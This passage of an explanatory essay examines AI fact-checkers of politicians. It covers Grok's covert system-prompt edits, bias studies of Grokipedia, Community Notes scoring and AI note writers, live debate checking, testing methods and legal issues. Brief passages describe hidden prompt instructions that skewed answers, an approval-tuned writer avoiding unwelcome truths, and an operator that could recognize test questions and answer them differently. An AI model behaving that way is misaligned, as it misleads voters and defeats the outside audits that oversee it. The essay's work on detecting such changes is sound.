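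Gaps in the sources an auditor can reach can also bias its results by accident. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a bot that drafts corrections of election rumors. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats what an official has already published. An auditor with the same problem might find a campaign's press release long before the county clerk's statement.

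### Grok's changing instructions

A chatbot's system prompt is the set of standing instructions its operator adds before the user's question. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had trouble with the system prompt of its chatbot Grok at least three times in 2025.

In February, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company removed it. While the instruction was in force, Grok could have answered a question about who spreads misinformation using only genuine sources and still left out the evidence against both men.

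On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised tighter review and began publishing Grok's prompts. But *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) points out that the altered prompt itself never became public.

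Publishing Grok's prompt did help in July, when outsiders could read new instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI deleted the second instruction, but later blamed separate code that had fed the bot outdated instructions for 16 hours. If xAI is right, the published prompt didn't include all the instructions the bot was following.

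People noticed the May and July prompt changes because the output was strange. But an instruction to distrust one state's health department would produce verdicts that looked normal. According to xAI, people without permission made the February and May changes, so even an operator with a fair owner needs to control who can edit the prompt.

### How Grokipedia portrays politicians

xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. It isn't an auditor, but it shows what can happen when one company's model describes thousands of politicians.

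Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 original articles and compared their sources with Wikipedia's. About 5.5 percent of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one website that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6 percent of the same articles on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's entries on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament also relied less on high-quality sources. Its article on the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt cited a conversation in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Wikipedia's blacklist naturally favors Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time for a Wikimedia company, but a second set of reliability scores gave similar results.

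*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares how the two encyclopedias portray people who served in national governments between 2016 and 2023. It covers 1,394 politicians with a usable article in both. The researchers took each politician's ideology from experts' ratings of the politician's party on nine scales, such as economic policy and gay rights. Four language models rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against its subject) to +2 (strongly biased in favor).

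On average, the models rated 39 percent of the Grokipedia articles and 30 percent of the Wikipedia articles as biased, mostly in the politician's favor. All four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, though the difference was smallest for Grok. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians on the economic right, with each standard deviation to the right raising a politician's rating by 0.22 points. More liberal views on gay rights lowered it by about 0.10. On Wikipedia, liberal views on gay rights raised the rating by 0.08, and economic views made no significant difference.

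No human checked these ratings, and politicians don't always share their party's views. The definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's own policy, although removing it left 86 percent of the ratings in a test sample unchanged. The models also differed widely in strictness. Claude rated 25 percent of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87 percent neutral. An operator could make coverage of politicians look mostly slanted or mostly neutral by choosing the model.

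The newest study, from November 2026, suggests a different pattern. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians, living and dead. A classifier, which is software that sorts text into categories, read each sentence and estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives, then did the same for liberals:

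lean = average probability of supporting conservatives − average probability of supporting liberals

For example, Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion in 2019. Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report the signing, but Grokipedia begins its sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's. Nothing in Grokipedia's sentence is false, so the slant comes entirely from the wording.

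Grokipedia made the most conservative politicians sound more conservative than Wikipedia did, and the most liberal ones more liberal. Among the 1,022 politicians in the November sample with voting records in Congress, biographies leaned further right the more conservatively the politician had voted, and this lean rose about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia (0.437 against 0.210 per unit of ideology). In a February sample of 1,162 politicians, 89 percent of Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53 percent of Democratic ones, which on its own looks like favoritism toward one party.

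To check whether Musk's political spending mattered, Koch and Posztos also compared 27 Republicans in races where his America PAC had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similarly contested races without its money. The difference was small enough to be chance, though with so few politicians the test could only rule out a large effect. The classifier also can't distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's side at length, which may explain part of the stretching.

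One study measured how favorable an article was and the other measured which side its author seemed to be on, so they don't really contradict each other. Neither shows that anyone at xAI ordered the slant. That hardly matters for Pruitt, because voters would read the same slanted text about her either way, and intent would be much harder to prove than a pattern.

### Platforms, states, newsrooms and parties

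A platform has the largest audience, and its management can change the rules at any time. Meta had paid outside fact-checkers to review posts on Facebook and Instagram since 2016, but it exempted politicians' own posts. On January 7, 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the fact-checkers too politically biased and announced the end of the program in the United States. Meta replaced it with notes that unpaid users write and rate. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide election under the new system. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, reports that some notes appeared on politicians' posts, which the old program had exempted.

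A government has a direct interest in an auditor's verdicts. In April 2023, India's government gave itself the power to set up a fact-check unit that could label online content about the government's own business "fake, false or misleading". A platform that left such content up risked losing its protection from liability for users' posts. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several press organizations sued. Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed in January 2024, and a third decided against the government that September, so the court struck the rule down. The objections included that the three words were vague and that the government would be judging claims about itself. An auditor with the same powers could get an opposition leader's true statement removed nationwide.

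Official bodies can also do this work well and be punished for it. During the 2020 American election, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ran a website that quickly answered rumors about voting. DiResta calls the site highly useful and says it is the reason President Trump fired the agency's director, Chris Krebs.

Newsrooms and charities have less power to abuse, but they also have less money. *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) describes financial trouble and government obstruction among the fact-checkers who met in Vilnius that June for their annual global conference. Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told the conference that political players had attacked fact-checkers to avoid accountability, and that AI summaries and dominant platforms were eroding fact-checkers' business models. Because of Meta's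 decision, for example, American fact-checkers lost income as well as an audience. Software makes checking cheaper, which should help small newsrooms, but a newsroom that rents its model and search tools from a large AI company depends on a supplier whose settings it can't inspect.

A party has the strongest motive to find its opponents' contradictions and none to publish its own. During a televised debate in November 2019, Britain's Conservative Party renamed its press office's Twitter account "factcheckUK" and used it to criticize Labour. Twitter warned the party not to do it again. A party could now run a real auditor under a similar name, with accurate quotations and working links, but never use it on its own candidates. Opponents have always dug up each other's old speeches, and this research is useful as long as viewers know who is paying for it, because voters can then discount what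 comes from a rival campaign.

A newsroom or charity with several funders seems the least bad choice to run an auditor for the general public, mainly because it can't censor anyone and has a reputation to lose. This is a judgment about incentives, and no study has compared the same auditor's verdicts under different kinds of operator.

### Removing politicians on a machine's verdict

Some people want verdicts to have consequences beyond embarrassment. In *IA en debates y entrevistas para romper las mentiras en tiempo real* (Diario Sabemos, 2026), the Spanish columnist Luis Sanz proposes using AI to expose lies during debates and interviews. Politicians would have to leave parliament or government once their lies passed a limit, and Sanz gives 30 percent as a generous example. Sanz fairly argues for live checking on the grounds that far more people watch a debate than ever see the fact checks.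 Sanz also accuses the opposition leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, of many deliberate lies and the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, of far fewer, and so seems to expect the penalty to fall mainly on Feijóo.

A limit of 30 percent sounds lenient until one allows for the auditor's mistakes. If a share f of a politician's claims is false, and the auditor is right with probability a on true and false claims alike, then:

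share called false = f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − a)

If a politician is wrong one time in ten and the auditor is right three times in four, the auditor would count exactly 30 percent of the politician's claims against them (0.075 + 0.225), and three quarters of those claims would be true. LiveFC, the live system described earlier, disputed 58 percent of Trump's claims and 50 percent of Biden's in their 2024 debate. Under Sanz's example, both parties would have had to replace their candidates.

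Politicians could also game the limit. Someone who made 40 false claims out of 100 could get under 30 percent by adding 34 true statements such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain". And a false claim isn't necessarily a lie. The auditor would have to show that the politician knew it was false, and a transcript alone can't prove that.

Supporters could reply that voters often learn of a lie too late to punish it. Donohue (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is coming for politicians*, points out that doctors, barristers and engineers who deceive their clients can lose the right to practice. However, they get a hearing first. Courts have occasionally removed politicians for lying too. In 2010, a British election court heard the evidence against the Labour MP Phil Woolas, found that he had knowingly made false statements about an opponent, and canceled his election. The case took two judges several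 days, although it concerned only a handful of statements in leaflets.

Donohue asks for a milder system that shows a live score for honesty and consistency along the bottom of the television screen. Even this would let the operator's politics affect the scores. Politicians would lose marks for contradicting their earlier statements or their party's position, and would lose the most when the contradiction "falls foul of economic orthodoxy". Two equally inconsistent politicians would get different scores if one disagreed with most economists.

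Penalties also raise the value of controlling the auditor. If ministers can lose office for crossing a threshold, every party will fight over who sets it, and the operator will be deciding who governs rather than only influencing the agenda.

### Approval by people who usually disagree

One safeguard is to publish a verdict only if people from opposing camps approve it. X's Community Notes is the largest test of this idea. Users rate each note 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the main formula, which predicts each rating:

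predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates these numbers from past ratings. People who tend to agree get similar viewpoint scores, and the last term accounts for support that comes from only one side. A note appears publicly if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some other conditions.

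Suppose a note corrects Pruitt's claim about hospitals. The raters form two equal camps with viewpoint scores of 0.8 and −0.8, and the average and the generosity term add to 0.2 for every rater. If both camps rate the note 1, the best fit is a helpfulness of 0.8 and a viewpoint of 0, and the note appears. If one camp rates it 1 and the other 0, the best fit is a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of about 0.63, so the note fails both tests and does not appear.

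The real system also holds back notes with few ratings. The effect is the same as starting each note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero:

helpfulness = r × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings and r is how far they exceed, on average, what the other terms predict. A note with r at 0.8 needs 9 ratings to reach 0.40, one at 0.6 needs 18, and one at 0.5 needs 36. Requiring more ratings protects against a few friends pushing a note through, but it delays publication. X publishes only about 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte proposes a rule that compares a note's ratings with those of notes X has already published. In a replay of past data, the rule would have published many more notes of similar quality, but typically less than an hour sooner, which is too late to help anyone watching a debate.

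AI now writes most of the Community Notes that people see on X. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work for X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the company's own AI writer produced 52 percent of the notes shown in June 2026. Human raters still decide which notes appear.

The best evidence on how those raters treat AI comes from a three-month field test on X, reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). The researchers' own AI writer published 1,614 notes, labeled as AI-written, on posts that also attracted 1,332 notes by people. Across 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on the scale from 0 to 1. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

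Raters were more likely to praise the AI notes for their sources and less likely to find the notes argumentative. But they were also more likely to call the notes unnecessary, often because the AI had corrected a joke as if it were a serious claim. An auditor that took Pruitt's sarcasm literally would make the same mistake.

X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human ones, 13 percent compared with 18 percent. Most of the human notes had been posted earlier and had collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes got slightly higher helpfulness scores. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers all AI writers over seven months, gives a higher display rate for AI notes (18.0 percent) than for human ones (8.9 percent). But it compares notes on different posts, so some of the gap may come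 from which posts the AI writers chose.

All these results measure approval, which isn't the same as accuracy. In the field test, critical raters called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often. Miller and colleagues train their AI note writer on which notes people have liked, and it deletes notes that early raters seem to reject. A system tuned this way will learn to avoid true statements that one side dislikes.

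This is a serious weakness for auditing politicians. In 2026, Spencer Pratt's supporters claimed that officials were rigging the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. According to DiResta, the Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the claim, and both people and bots wrote notes, but none won enough agreement to appear. Organized groups can make matters worse. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

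Cross-party approval is therefore much better at preventing unfair flags than at getting fair ones published. It would suit the part of an audit that can be done before a debate. Raters could spend months reviewing the conflict between Pruitt's 2023 interview and her 2022 leaflet, and the flag would be ready if she raised the subject in the debate.

### Open methods and a right of reply

X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders could do most of the research described above. DiResta (2026), writing in *Briefing* with two colleagues at Indicator, reports that six accounts run by X wrote 55 percent of all notes rated helpful in September. Community Notes was supposed to take decisions about the notes away from the company. X's paper and code showed that the company ran the accounts, but only after bots had been writing most of the published notes for some time.

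Miller and colleagues say their writer follows the same rules and uses the same interface as everyone else's. DiResta replies that X can still search its own posts and run its own models without paying the prices outsiders face. It drafted about 240,000 notes in June to get about 3,600 rated helpful. If an operator opened its platform to rival auditors, they could easily face much higher costs than its own auditor, even under the same rules.

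Donohue expects published methods to answer charges of bias, as they do for credit rating agencies. But the agencies published their methods before 2008 and still gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed, while the banks selling those securities paid the agencies' fees.

Published error rates would be more useful than a description of the method, provided that people outside the operator measure them. If reviewers examined 400 randomly chosen flags on each party's politicians and found errors in about 10 percent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points for each party. That is precise enough to reveal a large difference in how the auditor treats the parties. The operator would also have to publish the prompt, the permitted sources and the thresholds, with the date of every change.

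A right of reply lets the politician answer a flag. The experiments on reversals suggest that it works best before publication or alongside the flag, because clearing a politician afterwards undoes only part of the damage. The operator should therefore send Pruitt the flags from her archive a few days before the debate, so that she can point out that "I'd close it" had a second half. This would also give her time to prepare an excuse, but that seems acceptable. For new claims made during the debate, the operator can only promise to show her answer as prominently as the flag.

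American law can't easily require an auditor to publish replies from the politicians it criticizes. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. Many European countries give people a legal right to reply in the press or on television.

### Testing an auditor from outside

Outsiders can test the auditor for changes without the operator's permission. Kröger and Barkett adapted a method that needs only a model's answers. The tester asks the same questions many times on two occasions and turns each answer into a list of numbers, as the archive search described earlier does with statements. The tester averages each batch and measures how similar the two averages are. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, a program repeatedly shuffles the answers between the batches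 and counts how often the shuffled batches differ at least as much as the real ones.

Researchers tested a method for detecting changes to a model's instructions on three models, adding a religious belief or a conspiracy theory to some prompts and leaving others alone. The method sorted 95 to 100 percent of the cases correctly, even when the questions never mentioned the conspiracy theory. It also sorted all 50 cases correctly using Grok 4's long published prompt and a version altered to favor conservative Christianity. A watchdog could have used such a test to detect that someone had changed Grok's instructions, but not to find out who had done it or why.

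The method detects only changes in an auditor, so it would miss a bias that stayed constant. The method can also flag a change as trivial as a typing error in the prompt. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a weekly test would raise two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed (52 × 0.05 = 2.6). Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to the prompt, so nobody knows how well the method would detect a new list of permitted sources.

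An operator might also recognize the test questions and use different settings to answer them. Testers could make this harder by using real political claims and sending them through ordinary accounts. A university or newspaper could afford to run such tests regularly, along with the speaker-swap test described earlier, which checks for bias at a single moment. Regular testing would be one of the few safeguards that work without the operator's cooperation.

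### Whether competing auditors become partisan ones

Competition could limit any single operator's power. In the Grokipedia studies, researchers needed Wikipedia as a comparison to see what Grokipedia had changed. A second auditor would likewise let people see what the first one leaves out.

One objection to having competing auditors is that each party would end up with its own. People given a choice of bots already tend to pick one that shares their politics. Competition among cable news channels didn't give Americans a shared set of facts.

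One safeguard is to publish a flag only when auditors from both sides agree on it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs of statements are inconsistent, and each auditor catches 80 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. One auditor alone would raise 575 flags, and only 14 percent would be right. If the two erred independently, they would agree on about 89 flags, and 72 percent of those would be right.

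In practice the gain would be smaller, because two auditors with similar models and sources will make many of the same mistakes. The rule also gives each side a veto. An auditor loyal to Pruitt's party would never flag her, so the joint list would contain nothing about her. Community Notes has a similar problem with partisan claims.

It would be better to publish both auditors' verdicts on the same claims, with their evidence, and let journalists look into the disagreements. Many of these would be easy to settle, such as whether Pruitt voted for the budget, and an auditor that kept misreporting her vote would soon lose credibility with anyone outside her party. Disagreements about values, such as whether her vote betrayed rural voters, would remain. But partisan auditors that have to quote the same public record have less room to mislead than a single auditor nobody can check, so the objection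 seems to support shared archives and common formats more than a monopoly.

### Defamation and the EU's AI Act

A politician wrongly accused by an auditor might sue for defamation, but in the United States such suits would rarely succeed. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. An unintentional software error usually won't meet that standard. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and on the fact that the one journalist who saw the answer didn't believe it.

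An operator that tells millions of viewers its verdicts are reliable could hardly use that second argument. Its position would also weaken once the politician sent it proof of the error, because leaving the verdict up would then begin to look reckless. A quick correction process is therefore good legal protection.

European courts can be stricter. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg provisionally barred xAI from repeating a false statement by Grok that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated Grok's answer as xAI's own statement.

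The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to influence an election or how people vote. It exempts tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organizing a campaign. High-risk systems need risk management, records of their operation, human oversight and tested accuracy. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

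Whether the high-risk rules cover an auditor depends largely on what its maker says it is for. They would probably cover a party's tool for attacking opponents. A broadcaster would say that its auditor is meant to inform voters, not influence them, although the same caption could do both.

The Act is clearer about disclosure. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An operator that shows unreviewed verdicts in Europe would have to label them as AI output, but a newsroom whose editors approve each verdict would not.
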